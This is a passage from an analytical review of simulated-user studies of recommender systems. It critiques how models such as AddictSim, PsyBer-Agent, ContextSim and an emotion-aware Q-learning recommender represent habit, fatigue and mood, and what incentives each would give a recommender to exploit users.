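A recommender can exploit both the user who doesn't understand the consequences of opening the app and the user who understands them but opens it anyway. Both may end up equally badly off, but they need different remedies. Ognibene and colleagues suggest that treatment could make the consequences of a choice simpler and easier to see. On a platform, a clear display of time spent might do this for the first user, but it would help the second user less.

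Livella and colleagues say that complete disengagement raises concerns about sustainability, and they prefer a recommender that keeps use balanced. Yet in their scheme, Healthy users are the ones who follow the best long-run policy, so a Balanced user can at most do equally well. If leaving is the best policy for a given user, a recommender that moves this user from Healthy to Balanced serves the platform but leaves the user worse off. A company may accept this compromise more readily than losing the user, but the simulation would need to report the user's total reward under each recommender to show how much the user loses.

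### What a bandit can't show

None of these recommenders plans ahead. A bandit estimates how well each option performs now and cannot represent how today's recommendation will affect the user next week. It can create a habit by accident. It can also exploit an existing habit, because a user with a habit accepts more of the related content and the bandit responds by offering more of it.

In an invented example, a user accepts ordinary content 60 per cent of the time, which earns a PutIn module 0.2 per recommendation on average. The user at first accepts habit-forming content only 40 per cent of the time, which earns −0.2 on average, but this rate rises by one percentage point each time such content is shown, up to 90 per cent.

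A recommender that planned ahead would show the habit-forming content from the start. It would earn less than with ordinary content for the first 20 showings, break even overall after 41, and eventually earn 0.8 per recommendation. This would be inducing a state, because the early losses are worthwhile only if they build the user's habit. A bandit given the current acceptance rates would choose the ordinary content.

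But a bandit also has to explore. If it recommends at random a tenth of the time, it shows the habit-forming content in about one recommendation in 20. After 400 recommendations, the user accepts both kinds equally often. Once the bandit's estimate has caught up, it switches to the habit-forming content and stays there. A run of 100,000 steps leaves plenty of time for this to happen. The user ends up with the same habit as under the planning recommender, although the bandit never gave up reward to create it.

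Whether random showings create a habit by accident depends on how the modeller defines the habit. Suppose the user's acceptance of the habit-forming content falls by a tenth of a point each time the recommender shows ordinary content. The user then loses almost two points between random showings and gains only one from each showing, so the habit never builds up. The planning recommender would still create it by showing the content many times in a row. Habits learned by plain Q-learning don't fade with disuse, so users built this way are more likely to form habits by accident than users who forget.

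Making a recommender more short-sighted removes the incentive to build a habit in users, but it can't prevent a habit that arises from exploration. To prevent that kind, a company would have to watch how users change after they see each kind of content.

Q-learning, by contrast, can learn to accept a loss now for a gain later. Kasirzadeh and Evans used it in their simulation of political polarisation to mimic the deep-learning versions in recent research on media recommendation. For each user, their recommender tracks how many articles it has recommended from each of the three political sources and how many from each the user clicked. From these counts it learned when to polarise a user with opposing articles, which got few clicks at the time. They used plain Q-learning because it is guaranteed to approach the best policy given enough training, whereas a deep-learning version might have settled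 on a harmless policy because it failed to find the harmful one. The pattern also appeared with users who weren't in its training, such as an "extremely left" user who clicks left-wing articles half the time and others only 5 per cent of the time. Recommending articles that get few clicks at first is the kind of evidence for inducement that the bandit experiments can't provide.

A researcher could train the same kind of recommender on habit-prone users, using Q-learning on the NTRL population with a discount factor of 0 for some recommenders and close to 1 for others. If only the recommenders with the higher discount factor gave up early acceptances to build a habit, that would suggest inducement. The experiment wouldn't show whether real people form habits at anything like the speed of these users, because the Milan-Bicocca researchers chose their users' settings by hand, whereas Xu and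 colleagues fitted their craving model to viewing logs.

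## A craving model fitted to short-video logs

AddictSim, which Xu and colleagues presented in April 2026, is a language model that predicts how long a user will watch the next video, given what they have just watched. The researchers trained it using the craving model they had fitted to viewing logs as the reward. They used it to compare ways of ordering videos but did not train a recommender against it.

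### The regression

The economic model of addiction needs a utility for each video, and viewing logs don't contain one. Xu and colleagues replace it with a preference score p, which adds two numbers. One is the probability of a click, as estimated by a standard neural recommendation model. The other is the completion rate, meaning watch time divided by the video's length. Consumption is C = log₁₀(1 + t), where t is the watch time in seconds, so 9 seconds count as 1 and 99 seconds as 2. The researchers then use least squares to find the coefficients that best fit

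p = aC − ½bC² + wCT

T is the craving stock, which adds up the C values of earlier videos in the same session with decreasing weights. A gap of more than 60 minutes starts a new session with an empty stock. The equation uses the first three terms of Gruber and Köszegi's utility function. In these terms, a and b describe ordinary enjoyment with diminishing returns, and w is the craving coefficient, which the researchers treat as the strength of addiction. The equation omits the terms for harm from the stock, so craving never harms this simulated user.

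One dataset, from *A Large-scale Dataset with Behavior, Attributes, and Content of Mobile Short-video Platform* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2025), contains 1,019,568 interactions from 10,000 hired volunteers who used Kuaishou, a large Chinese video app. The other, from *KuaiRec* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022), covers 1,411 Kuaishou users and 3,327 videos. Almost every user saw every video because Gao and colleagues spent 15 days inserting the missing ones into people's feeds, so the researchers partly chose what these users watched.

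The fitted w was positive in both datasets. Xu and colleagues report that users' utility peaks after 6.7 minutes in the larger group and 4.9 minutes in the smaller one. They call the time before the peak the addiction phase and the time after it the recovery phase, in which users tire and eventually stop.

They also fitted the model to data from other kinds of platform. On the shopping site Taobao, the marginal gain from further use stayed nearly constant, which they interpret as a sign of almost no addiction. In a dataset that mixes text and video posts, the score rose for the first 30 seconds with text and for two to three minutes with video. The rise lasted longest for short videos. But the Taobao data record ad displays and clicks, with no videos to complete, so part of the contrast may come from how the score works.

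Xu and colleagues also cite as support a finding that students at the Arab Open University watched for an average of 5.63 minutes per view, but those students were watching lectures. In a companion study, *The role of socio-economic disparities in varying the viewing behavior of e-learners*, the same researchers (El Samad and Hamid, 2015) describe recordings of a first-level course and conclude that students used them strategically, especially when revising for exams. A similar viewing time for lectures is not evidence of addiction.

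### What the peak measures

Xu and colleagues calculate the peak as a/b, which in their equation is the value of C at which a single video scores highest if the user has watched nothing before it. A peak of 6.7 minutes corresponds to a C of 2.61. Most videos in the larger dataset last less than a minute, so they end before the peak. Because of the logarithm, the peak is also sensitive to small errors in a/b. Lowering or raising a/b by 0.1 moves the peak from 6.7 minutes to 5.3 or 8.4.

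The fitted equation can't produce a user who tires over the course of a session, because with a positive w, a larger stock T raises the score at every watch time and moves the peak out to (a + wT)/b. The researchers plot utility against cumulative watch time and explain that users tire once T passes a threshold, but their equation has no threshold.

The decline after the peak could instead come from the completion rate, which puts watch time on both sides of the regression. Suppose someone finishes a 30-second video and later watches 400 seconds of a 10-minute one. C rises from 1.49 to 2.60, while the completion rate falls from 1 to 0.67. If the click estimates are equal, the score falls as watch time rises, even though this person hasn't tired of the videos. Very long watch times are possible only with long videos (or many replays), and people finish long videos less often.

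A positive w doesn't require craving either. In another invented example, two users each watch 30 seconds of a 60-second video. The keen user has an estimated click probability of 0.8 and watched the previous video for 60 seconds. The lukewarm user has a click probability of 0.2 and watched the previous one for 5 seconds. Their scores are 1.3 and 0.7. If T is the C value of the previous video, comparing them gives a w of 0.4, even though neither user's tastes have changed. Fitting each user separately removes this problem, but a similar one remains because the same person may watch everything for longer on a free evening than on a busy morning.

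The click half of the score is also a problem because Shang and colleagues list likes, comments, follows, shares and other reactions alongside watch time, but no clicks. Kuaishou's feed shows one video at a time and users swipe to the next, so it isn't clear what would count as a click.

### How the stock weights past videos

In Becker and Murphy's stock, recent consumption counts most. The formula that Xu and colleagues print has the opposite effect. For the k-th video in a session it is

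T = sum over earlier videos j of (1 − σ)^j · C(j)

where j is the video's position counted from the start of the session. In the main analysis σ is 0.9, so the first video has a weight of 0.1, the second 0.01 and the third 0.001. A stock that fades by 90 per cent at each step would give the latest video a weight of 1, the one before it 0.1, and so on. The difference shows up in two invented sessions with the same five watch times in a different order.

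| Watch times before the sixth video | Stock as in Becker and Murphy | Stock as printed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds, then four of 5 seconds | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| Four of 5 seconds, then 60 seconds | 1.87 | 0.09 |

The two formulas rank the sessions in opposite orders. With the printed formula, T is little more than a tenth of the C value of the session's first video, and w would mostly measure whether people who watch the first video for a long time give later videos higher scores.

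The mistake may be only in the printed formula. An example prompt in the paper's appendix includes a stock of 3.17. With σ at 0.9, the printed formula would give that figure only if someone watched a video for longer than the universe has existed. The example may use a lower σ, since Xu and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 when training the simulator, or the program may use a different formula. They have released their code, which anyone repeating the study should check first.

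Even with the order corrected, the model would have a very short memory. At σ = 0.9 the stock is almost full after a single video and hardly grows after that, which is a strange way to represent an addiction that builds with cumulative watching. The researchers tested other values and found that a/b hardly changed, while their measure of addiction strength was highest near σ = 0.5. They explain that at a low σ the current video dominates and deep addiction can't accumulate. But in their formula, a low σ makes past viewing fade slowly, so more of it accumulates.

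### Who counts as addicted

Xu and colleagues grouped users by number of views. Those with fewer than 100 views had a w close to zero. Those with 100 to 200 had the highest w but a fairly early peak, and those with more than 300 had a moderate w and a late peak. If w measures addiction, the heaviest users are less strongly addicted than those with 100 to 200 views, although their addictive phase lasts longer.

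The researchers also estimated w for each person and counted everyone with a positive value as addicted. This threshold is very low, because a user with no craving will still get a positive estimate half the time if the estimation errors are symmetric around zero. Some estimates may also be based on very little data, since the researchers kept anyone with at least five interactions and each personal regression has three coefficients.

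The paper reports the "proportion of addictive users" as 49.3 per cent for men and 50.7 per cent for women. The figures for young, middle-aged and old users are 35.9, 34.1 and 30.0 per cent. Each set adds up to 100, which suggests that the figures show how addicted users are divided among the groups rather than what share of each group is addicted. Readers would need to know how many users in the dataset belong to each group to compare susceptibility.

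Shang and colleagues report the missing gender split, with 57.1 per cent men and 42.9 per cent women among their volunteers. If the sample that Xu and colleagues analysed had the same split, women were about 37 per cent more likely than men to have a positive w. If Xu and colleagues instead published rates rescaled to add up to 100, the gap is only 3 per cent. They call the difference minor, which fits the second reading better.

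They also conclude that younger users are significantly more addicted, but the age figures can't support this without base rates. If half of all users were young, for example, a 35.9 per cent share of addicted users would mean that young people were less susceptible than average.

None of this tests whether w is related to addiction as psychologists measure it. In *Can't Stop Scrolling*, Wang, Sukiennik and colleagues assessed short-video users with a standardised psychological instrument, and a similar assessment could show whether people with a high w report losing control. A weak match wouldn't be surprising, since *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) found it rather difficult to identify addicted TikTok users from their usage alone. Another approach is to compare what people watch with what they planned to watch, though the logs used for AddictSim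 don't record users' plans. The economist Renjie Bao makes this comparison with data from a short-drama platform, in work quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Short Videos, Big Self-Control Problems* (2026).

### Training the language model

AddictSim's prompt contains recent videos with their categories, lengths and watch times, details of the current video, and the user's craving stock. The model outputs a predicted C for the current video. Xu and colleagues trained it with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method. The model generates several answers to the same prompt, and GRPO makes those with rewards above the group's average more likely. A penalty keeps the model from moving too far from its starting point.

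The reward is the fitted utility added up over a session, with part of it assigned to each video. Training has two stages. In the first, the reward uses the average a, b and w of all users, so that the model learns typical behaviour. In the second, it uses each user's own coefficients. The researchers argue that personal coefficients vary too much to be a good starting point, and in their tests, removing either stage made AddictSim perform worse.

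The table gives the average error in predicted total consumption per session for the same language model after different kinds of training.

| Training | Error, 10,000-user dataset | Error, *KuaiRec* |
|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 6.84 | 2.79 |
| Supervised, on actual watch times | 3.12 | 2.25 |
| GRPO | 2.33 | 2.02 |
| PPO, an older reinforcement learning method | 2.28 | 1.96 |
| AddictSim | 2.03 | 1.72 |

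AddictSim's error was 11 to 12 per cent below that of the best alternative. It also beat ordinary GRPO when the researchers repeated the test on the larger dataset with three other language models. For individual videos, its error was only slightly lower than PPO's, at 0.63 against 0.65 on the larger dataset and 0.29 against 0.30 on *KuaiRec*. Xu and colleagues don't state the units of these errors. If they are in units of C, the model's output, an error of 0.63 means being wrong by a factor of about four. For a 10-second view, the model might predict 46 seconds or less than 2.

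The accuracy gain from this training is puzzling because the printed reward contains no term for how long the user actually watched. A model that only maximised this reward would predict at least 6.7 minutes for an average user with an empty stock, even for a 20-second clip. Yet the methods with this reward made smaller errors than supervised training on actual watch times. The penalty for moving away from the starting model can't explain this, since the untrained model made the largest errors. The training program may contain something that the paper's equations leave out.

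Better predictions also wouldn't show that the model learned craving, because the personal values of a and b already describe how long different people tend to watch. Training another copy with w fixed at zero would show whether the craving term improves the predictions. Comparing the results with a simple rule, such as predicting each user's average watch time, would also help readers judge the errors, because every row in the table uses a language model.

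### Changing the order of the videos

Xu and colleagues then used AddictSim to test two existing re-ranking algorithms, CP-Fair and P-MMF, which were designed to spread exposure more evenly among content providers. They treated the broadest video categories as the providers, so that less popular videos moved up the list. AddictSim predicted a watch time for each video in the new order, and they used the addiction model to measure the result.

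Replacing the standard ranking with either re-ranking algorithm moved the peak from 6.7 minutes to about 2.3 minutes and changed w from positive to negative. The researchers conclude that varied, less popular videos disrupt addictive patterns, and suggest that platforms and regulators adopt such algorithms for teenagers, although the dataset used in the test excludes everyone under 20.

The same equation served as AddictSim's training reward and as the measure of success in the re-ranking test. If it wrongly counts long videos as tiredness, or keen users as addicted, the error affects both the training and the test. AddictSim's accuracy on logged sessions doesn't validate the re-ranking result, because those users watched the videos in the original order. An independent test would reorder real people's feeds and ask them about loss of control.

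Even if real users would respond in the same way, an earlier peak and a negative w could mean that people get less out of the new order because its first videos are worse. A dull feed would probably also look less addictive by this measure, and the model has no separate welfare measure to distinguish protecting users from boring them. The researchers leave the trade-off between diversity and engagement to future work.

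The researchers suggest that platforms could use the model to retain adult users, for whom the aim may shift from stopping use to "engagement management". They base this on the claim that similar content is a main cause of fatigue, but conclude from the re-ranking test that similar content keeps people watching for longer. Both could be true if similar content holds users early in a session and tires them later. Adding variety, which the researchers recommend for protecting teenagers, could then also help a platform retain users if it did so just before they would otherwise leave.

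No one appears to have published a replication or a detailed critique of AddictSim. *Beyond Action Imitation* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an advertising simulator at the Chinese company Tencent, cites it only in passing. Chen and colleagues argue that simulators that predict only actions easily learn shortcuts and give little indication of why a recommender fails to satisfy users. This objection applies to AddictSim because it outputs a single number, and a correct watch time could come from craving, enjoyment or the length of the video.

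### Incentives for a recommender trained on this user

The fitted equation suggests what a recommender rewarded for watch time would learn from such a user. Suppose that w is positive and that the user watches each video until the score peaks, at C = (a + wT)/b. If the stock works as in Becker and Murphy's model with σ at 0.9, one extra unit of C now adds w/b to the next video, a tenth of that to the one after, and almost nothing to later ones. The recommender could gain a little by giving up some watch time now to build craving, but nine tenths of the gain would come from the next video. It would gain nothing from building a habit that outlasts the session, because the stock is empty at the start of each one.

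The printed formula would create a different incentive. An extra unit of C on the first video would add 0.1w/b to every later video in the session, or 2w/b in total over the next 20. An extra unit on the second video would add only 0.19w/b in total. A recommender that planned ahead would therefore learn to open every session with its most gripping video, even if that made the second video less gripping. An experimenter might mistake this for a finding about how platforms hook their users, but it would result entirely from where the formula places an exponent.

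## Simulated users with mood and fatigue

AddictSim simulates users' craving but not their mood or fatigue. Other simulators include satisfaction, fatigue or mood, mostly to evaluate existing recommenders. A few researchers have also designed recommenders that respond to such states.

*A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems* (Hasan and Bunescu, 2025) reviews 207 papers on recommenders that take feelings into account. It separates emotions, which are brief and respond to something specific, from moods, which are vaguer and last longer. The difference matters for a recommender that plans ahead, because it can gain from changing a user's state only while the change lasts. Hasan and Bunescu also say that matching products to people's emotions can raise engagement and satisfaction, and possibly the intention to buy. Such a recommender could do harm if it raised engagement without raising satisfaction.

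### Three states that change with every item

*PsyBer-Agent*, from October 2026, gives each simulated user three latent states between 0 and 1. Cognitive reserve (C) is roughly the opposite of fatigue. Emotional satisfaction (E) is how pleased the user is, and self-congruence (S) is how well recent items suit the user's idea of themselves. After each item the states change as follows, with a cut-off at 0 and 1:

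C(t+1) = C(t) + 0.35(A − F)
E(t+1) = E(t) + 0.35(E* − E(t))
S(t+1) = S(t) + 0.35(S* − S(t))

The item's attraction A is the average of its novelty and its mismatch with the user's profile. Its fatigue effect F is the average of its complexity (estimated from features such as text length) and its similarity to recent items. The satisfaction target E* is the average of the item's fit with the profile, that fit multiplied by novelty, and a popularity score. The target S* is the fit minus a penalty, which applies when the item is closer to the user's latest choices than to their long-term tastes.

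Two invented films show how the first two states can move in opposite directions.

| | Familiar film | Unusual film |
|---|---|---|
| Fit with profile | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Novelty | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Similarity to recent items | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Complexity | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Popularity | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Change in cognitive reserve | −0.12 | +0.16 |
| Satisfaction target | 0.52 | 0.38 |

A user who starts with both states at 0.5 and watches four such familiar films ends with almost no cognitive reserve and slightly higher satisfaction. The unusual film restores the reserve, partly because it is a poor match for the user.

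The states also differ in how long they last. Satisfaction moves 35 per cent of the way to its target with each item, so after five items only about 12 per cent of an earlier difference remains. That makes it closer to an emotion than a mood. Changes in cognitive reserve persist in full until other items reverse them, and the equations include no recovery through rest.

A recommender that plans ahead could therefore gain more from changing cognitive reserve than from changing satisfaction, if reserve affects clicks. The equations don't specify whether it does. A small neural network learns that link from logs, and a language model can take over when the network's confidence is low. The language model's instructions describe the states as "reference signals, not hard constraints".

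### Turning click logs into state paths

Click logs don't record anyone's cognitive reserve, so the researchers ran each person's logged clicks through the three equations in order, as if the simulated user had chosen those items. This produces a reference path for the states. Unbalanced optimal transport, a matching method, then pairs the steps of a simulated session with the best-matching logged clicks, even if the two sequences differ in length. The network learns to choose the paired items.

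When a paired item isn't on the page that the simulated user sees, the training procedure moves that item's share of the probability to "skip". A skip in the training data therefore usually means that the page lacked what the real person had clicked, not that the person was tired, so the network has little chance to learn how fatigue changes real skipping.

The researchers also measured how far the simulated states were from the reference path, and chose the update rate of 0.35 partly because it gave the smallest error of the five rates they tried. But the same equations produce both paths. For example, an update rate of 0 would freeze both, so the error would be zero if they started from the same point. *PsyBer-Agent* says that the measure shows internal consistency and that nobody has checked the states against independent psychological measurements. It also says that if the equations are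 wrong, training on these paths may partly reinforce the mistake.

### How well the simulated clicks match real ones

The simulator comes with seven recommenders, ranging from a popularity list to neural networks that predict the next choice from recent ones. The researchers scored all seven for accuracy on logs and six for how realistically the simulated users responded. The correlation between how often simulated and real users chose each item was 0.52 to 0.55 for magazine subscriptions, but only 0.12 to 0.19 for films.

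The error also varied between recommenders. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, the gap between simulated and real film choices was 0.33 for a standard matrix-factorisation recommender and 0.65 for SASRec, one of the neural recommenders. The simulator imitated users fairly well for the first but poorly for the second, which would affect any comparison of their simulated clicks. The researchers don't claim that the simulator can predict which recommender would win a live test.

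In another test, 500 real people and 500 simulated users saw the same recommendations. The people clicked at a rate of 0.300 and the simulated users at 0.296. Removing the simulated users' memory lowered their rate to 0.278, and removing their user profiles as well lowered it to 0.250.

Two further measures in that test provide little information about users, although the scores look equally close. They record whether the recommended list contains items that the researchers had held back, and how high it ranks them. Both groups saw the same lists, so the scores should be identical regardless of who clicks. The human scores, 0.2380 and 0.1166, are the same to four decimal places as the offline scores of LightGCN, one of the seven recommenders, on the magazine data.

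In another comparison, five simulators had to reproduce real film choices from the same pages. PsyBer-Agent picked the logged action 27.5 per cent of the time, and Agent4Rec, a 2024 simulator with 1,000 language-model users, did so 19.3 per cent of the time. If each page offered four items and a skip, as on the researchers' test website, random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. PsyBer-Agent's click rate was off by 0.406, about a hundred times its error in the test with real people, so the close match in that test is evidence only for that set-up.

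### What the states add

Removing the three states made the simulator worse, but by very different amounts. In one ablation, the error in the click rate rose from 0.26 to 0.75. In another, on film data, it rose from 0.40 to 0.45 and accuracy fell from 28.0 to 24.5 per cent. The states carry some useful information in both cases, but it could just be about which items resemble each other, since most inputs to the equations are similarities.

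The second ablation also changed the weights in the equations. In one variant, popularity made up 60 per cent of the satisfaction target instead of a third. Its click-rate error was 0.394, against 0.400 with the original weights, and all eight versions came within 0.010 of the original. The versions can therefore hardly be told apart from click logs, yet popularity would count almost twice as much under the 60 per cent version for a recommender optimised for user satisfaction.

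Self-congruence could serve as a welfare measure, because it falls when items match a recent binge better than the user's long-term tastes. But the researchers calculate both kinds of taste from a person's history before the simulation starts. If a recommender gave the user a new taste during the run, self-congruence wouldn't reflect it.

### Training a recommender on these users

The study doesn't train a recommender against its simulated users, so it can't show how one would learn to influence their states. If low cognitive reserve reduces clicks, a recommender that plans ahead could get more clicks by mixing in unusual films. If tired users click more readily, it could get more clicks by tiring them. In a simulation of 10,000 film viewers, all three states generally declined as browsing went on. These users can click or skip but can't leave, so a recommender that exhausts them loses no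 visits.

Simulating users seems affordable. *PsyBer-Agent* reports a cost of about $4.45 per thousand sessions, and 100,000 sessions took under seven hours. Realism over long sessions is a bigger problem. The paper's main score was 19 per cent lower at 50 steps than in short runs, and 55 per cent lower at 100. A recommender that gives up clicks early to change a user's state would make its gains in those later steps, where the simulation is less realistic. The paper itself lists optimising manipulative recommendation strategies as a possible misuse.

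### Moods from a simulated daily life

ContextSim, the simulator presented in *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* in April 2026, bases users' moods on their simulated lives outside the recommender. A language model writes each user a daily schedule in half-hour slots, based on personality, the day of the week, the weather and earlier activities. When the user opens the recommender, the simulator takes their current situation from the schedule, including their mood, energy level and latest activity. A second language model, trained on explanations of real people's choices, then acts as the user.

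ContextSim's simulated viewers rated films lower when stressed or sad, and moderately high when bored. They also gave higher ratings after rest or a social gathering than after work or chores. The researchers point out that psychologists have found a similar effect of mood on judgement. But the language model may lower a rating because stressed people do so in the text it was trained on. The real film ratings don't include viewers' moods, so they can't confirm the size of the effect.

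The mood also adds little to accuracy. Adding the whole situation, including mood, to the time and place reduced the average rating error from 0.464 to 0.458. In a separate check against survey answers from real online shoppers, a language-model judge rated 55 per cent of the simulated situations as fully in line with the answers, the lowest figure among the five parts of the context.

A recommender can exploit a mood only if the mood changes how users rank the items, not just their average ratings. Suppose a drama gets 4.2 from happy users and 3.6 from sad ones, while a comedy gets 4.0 and 3.4. The drama is the better choice in both moods, so knowing the user's mood doesn't help the recommender. The study reports changes in ranking for places, with dramas more popular at home, but for moods it gives only average ratings.

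As the researchers describe it, the schedule doesn't depend on what the recommender shows. In the version they use for most results, a summary of 30 simulated days becomes a permanent part of the user's description, so even a stressful afternoon doesn't change the user's mood from one session to the next. Given the averages above, a recommender that could influence mood would have a reason to cheer people up, at least if ratings were its reward. With the two-mood user, who watched more when low, the incentive was the opposite.

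### When a tired user leaves

Users in ContextSim can leave, unlike those in PsyBer-Agent. A separate memory records how tired and satisfied they have felt with the recommender, so the recommender can affect these feelings, though not their daily mood. On each page, the user first marks items as worth watching or skipping. The language model then estimates the user's fatigue, curiosity and boredom and picks an action, such as turning the page, clicking or leaving. Fatigue has no formula or threshold, so an experimenter can't increase it by 10 per cent and see what changes.

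If simulated users can leave when tired, a recommender that earns from engagement earns less by tiring them, but this doesn't guarantee better recommendations. For example, suppose a user leaves when fatigue reaches 1. A light video adds 0.1 and is worth 1 to the user, while a demanding one adds 0.2 and is worth 3. The user would leave after ten light videos, worth 10 in total, or five demanding ones, worth 15. A recommender that earns the same from each video would show only the light ones. PsyBer-Agent's fatigue equation would create the same incentive if its users could leave, because longer and more complex items drain their reserve faster.

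ContextSim used simulated users to improve a real recommender. It ranked several possible settings by how the simulated users responded and deployed the best one. The share of items that real users viewed rose from 0.521 to 0.589, and their satisfaction score rose from 3.82 to 4.24. Settings chosen by a standard offline accuracy measure reached only 0.535 and 3.86.

This is good evidence that the simulation helped the researchers choose among ready-made settings, and engagement and satisfaction did rise together. But a recommender that learns by trial and error could find strategies that none of those settings contained. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* leaves policies that adapt and influence users over time to future work, and says they may require simulated users whose preferences keep changing.

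### A recommender that steps in after three bad days

Jain, Pitsko and colleagues (2025), in *Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation*, trained a recommender to respond to emotions. They simulated 1,000 users and 1,000 short videos over 30 days. On ordinary days, a conventional model recommends the video the user is most likely to watch. After three days of mainly negative or neutral emotion, a Q-learning recommender with a discount factor of 0.95 takes over.

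Its reward has three parts. The first is engagement, such as watch time and scrolling. The second is a bonus of 1 when the user moves from a negative emotion to a neutral or positive one. The third rewards improvements in the factors that a statistical analysis of the simulated data had identified as causes of later emotions.

The combined system cut the average number of negative days from 5.22 with the conventional model alone to 2.14. The share of users who swung repeatedly between strong positive and strong negative emotions fell from 57.5 to 0.4 per cent, while engagement fell by only 2.25 per cent.

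Those results depend on what counts as an emotion. Jain and colleagues sorted the simulated days into five groups by behaviour and named each group.

| Behaviour during the day | Label |
|---|---|
| High interaction and steady viewing | Happy |
| A burst of likes and shares | Excited |
| Passive use and low engagement | Disappointed |
| Much scrolling and little watching | Stressed |
| No activity | Churned |

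An extra rule marks users as stressed when their engagement drops sharply. A neural network predicted the labels with 98.3 per cent accuracy, but its inputs included the kinds of behaviour the researchers had used to make the labels.

In this simulation, a user who watches compulsively every day is happy, and one who cuts down to see friends is stressed. The emotion summarizes engagement and is not a separate state that affects it, so a recommender that raises engagement will often appear to improve emotions. The third part of the reward has the same problem, since the strongest "causes" of next-day happiness were watch time, scrolling time and rising engagement. Watch time was also among the three strongest "causes" of next-day stress.

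### Taking the emotion out of the reward

In an ablation, Jain and colleagues removed the emotional part of the reward in one version and the engagement part in another. The first version comes close to testing what a recommender would do with the same users if it were rewarded only for engagement.

| | Full reward | No reward for emotion | No reward for engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative days | 14.98 | 15.45 | 14.98 |
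| Days to recover | 7.82 | 7.74 | 7.82 |
| Average emotion (higher is better) | −0.006 | −0.029 | −0.029 |
| Engagement | 0.188 | 0.181 | 0.188 |

Without the reward for emotion, users spent about half a day more per month in negative emotion. In the table, they also recovered slightly faster, but the accompanying text says they recovered more slowly. The recommender trained only for engagement got less engagement than the one with the full reward, so the table gives no evidence that bad moods increased engagement.

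It is hard to conclude more from these numbers. The full system has 15 negative days here but 2.14 in the main results, and Jain and colleagues don't explain the difference. They also don't report how much the figures vary between training runs, so a difference of half a day could be chance. Removing the reward for engagement left engagement unchanged to three decimal places.

In a better test, the simulated user's mood would influence watch time but would not be calculated from engagement. The researcher would train one recommender on watch time alone and another on watch time and mood, and could then check whether the first exploits or induces unhappiness.

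### A bonus that pays for relapses

The reward for recovery could train a recommender to induce bad moods, because there is no matching penalty when a user's mood gets worse. The recommender receives only one bonus if a user recovers for good, but one every second day if the user alternates between negative and neutral emotion. Neutral days also count towards keeping the Q-learning recommender in charge. If it took over on day four, it could collect about 13 bonuses by day 30.

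Jain and colleagues' results don't suggest that their recommender did this on a large scale. Day-to-day changes in emotion fell by 37.8 per cent. But their measure of repeated swings counts only strong emotions, so it would miss a user who moved between mildly negative and neutral. Subtracting 1 from the reward whenever the user's emotion turns negative would remove the incentive, because the penalty for a relapse would cancel the reward for the next recovery. Rewards based on something other than engagement can also make a user's bad mood valuable to a recommender.

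### Spacing out pleasant experiences

A recommender could also step in before the user feels bad and limit how often a pleasant experience recurs. With Henry and colleagues' opponent-process equations, one can calculate this limit for a user who receives identical doses round the clock.

| Time between doses | Doses per day | Average effect on mood |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 48 | −0.66 |
| 1 hour | 24 | −0.14 |
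| 2 hours | 12 | +0.01 |
| 4 hours | 6 | +0.03 |
| 8 hours | 3 | +0.02 |

A regulator that maximised mood would allow about one dose every four hours. Doses less than about 1 hour 45 minutes apart do more harm than good. A recommender that earned a fixed amount per dose would instead deliver doses as fast as it could.

The recommender would do the same if doses had no aftermath, so the low mood would be a side effect, and this wouldn't be exploiting or inducing. Whether a recommender would also use the aftermath depends on how mood affects behaviour, which a modeller would have to add to Henry and colleagues' equations.

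The safe frequency also depends on how the negative effect grows as the second store fills. In Henry and colleagues' equations, the effect reaches half its maximum when the store contains 9 doses. If it reached that level at 4.5 doses, the same user would need about 12 hours between doses to break even.

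## What data from real people say about these states

The safe interval between doses in Henry and colleagues' work depended on a curve they chose, and most numbers in these simulators also depend on researchers' choices. Experiments on real people can supply some of these numbers, and are most informative about habit and least informative about mood.

### Paying people to use social media less

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tested for habit by paying people to cut down on phone use and measuring their use after the payments stopped. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults, whose Android phones recorded every five seconds which app was on the screen. The researchers tracked total time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which averaged 153 minutes a day at the start. A randomly chosen quarter of participants could earn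 $2.50 for each hour they cut from this total over three weeks, and they learned of the offer three weeks in advance.

| Three-week period | Daily use compared with the unpaid group |
|---|---|
| Waiting for the bonus | −5 minutes |
| Bonus in effect | −56 minutes |
| First period afterwards | −19 minutes |
| Second period afterwards | −12 minutes |

Allcott and colleagues fitted a version of the craving stock to these effects. In the notation used earlier, with three weeks as one step, δ is 0.70 and each unit of stock raises use by 0.34 units. The paid group ended the bonus period with a stock 56 units lower, so in the next period it used 0.34 × 56 = 19 minutes less. By the period after that, 30 per cent of the stock gap (17 units) remained and the lower use had added another 19, for a total of 36. This gives the 0.34 × 36 = 12 minutes in the last row.

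The experiment therefore constrains both the fade rate and the strength of the link to behaviour. If the stock fades steadily, half of it disappears in about 12 days. The change in use has a longer half-life, nearly five weeks, because people who use less also add less to the stock. AddictSim leaves out this kind of habit because its stock empties after an hour's break.

The estimates suggest that the average participant has no tipping point. The invented user with a tipping point watched 0.3 units more for every unit of stock (the pull), while only 0.2 units faded, so a habit could feed itself. For the average participant, the pull is 0.34, well below the 0.70 that fades, so a temporary push in either direction dies away. Some individuals could still have a tipping point, since the researchers estimated one fade rate and one pull for everybody.

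The model was bound to fit the three measured effects (during the bonus and in the two periods after it) because they determined its three unknowns. We also can't tell from two later periods whether habit fades at a constant rate or, as in *Ex2Vec*, more and more slowly. The kind of habit is unclear too. A user who learns by Q-learning could produce a similar pattern, because each visit during the bonus costs the user money and so lowers the learned value of opening the app. That value then takes further visits to recover. Allcott and colleagues suggest other possible causes, including neglected online friendships and automatic responses to cues.

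For a recommender, the largest gap is that the tracking app didn't record what people were viewing. In the fitted model, every minute adds equally to the habit stock. A recommender would therefore build the most habit by getting the most minutes now, and a myopic policy would choose the same items as a far-sighted one. Giving up engagement now to build a habit makes sense only if some items build more habit per minute than others, which the experiment didn't measure.

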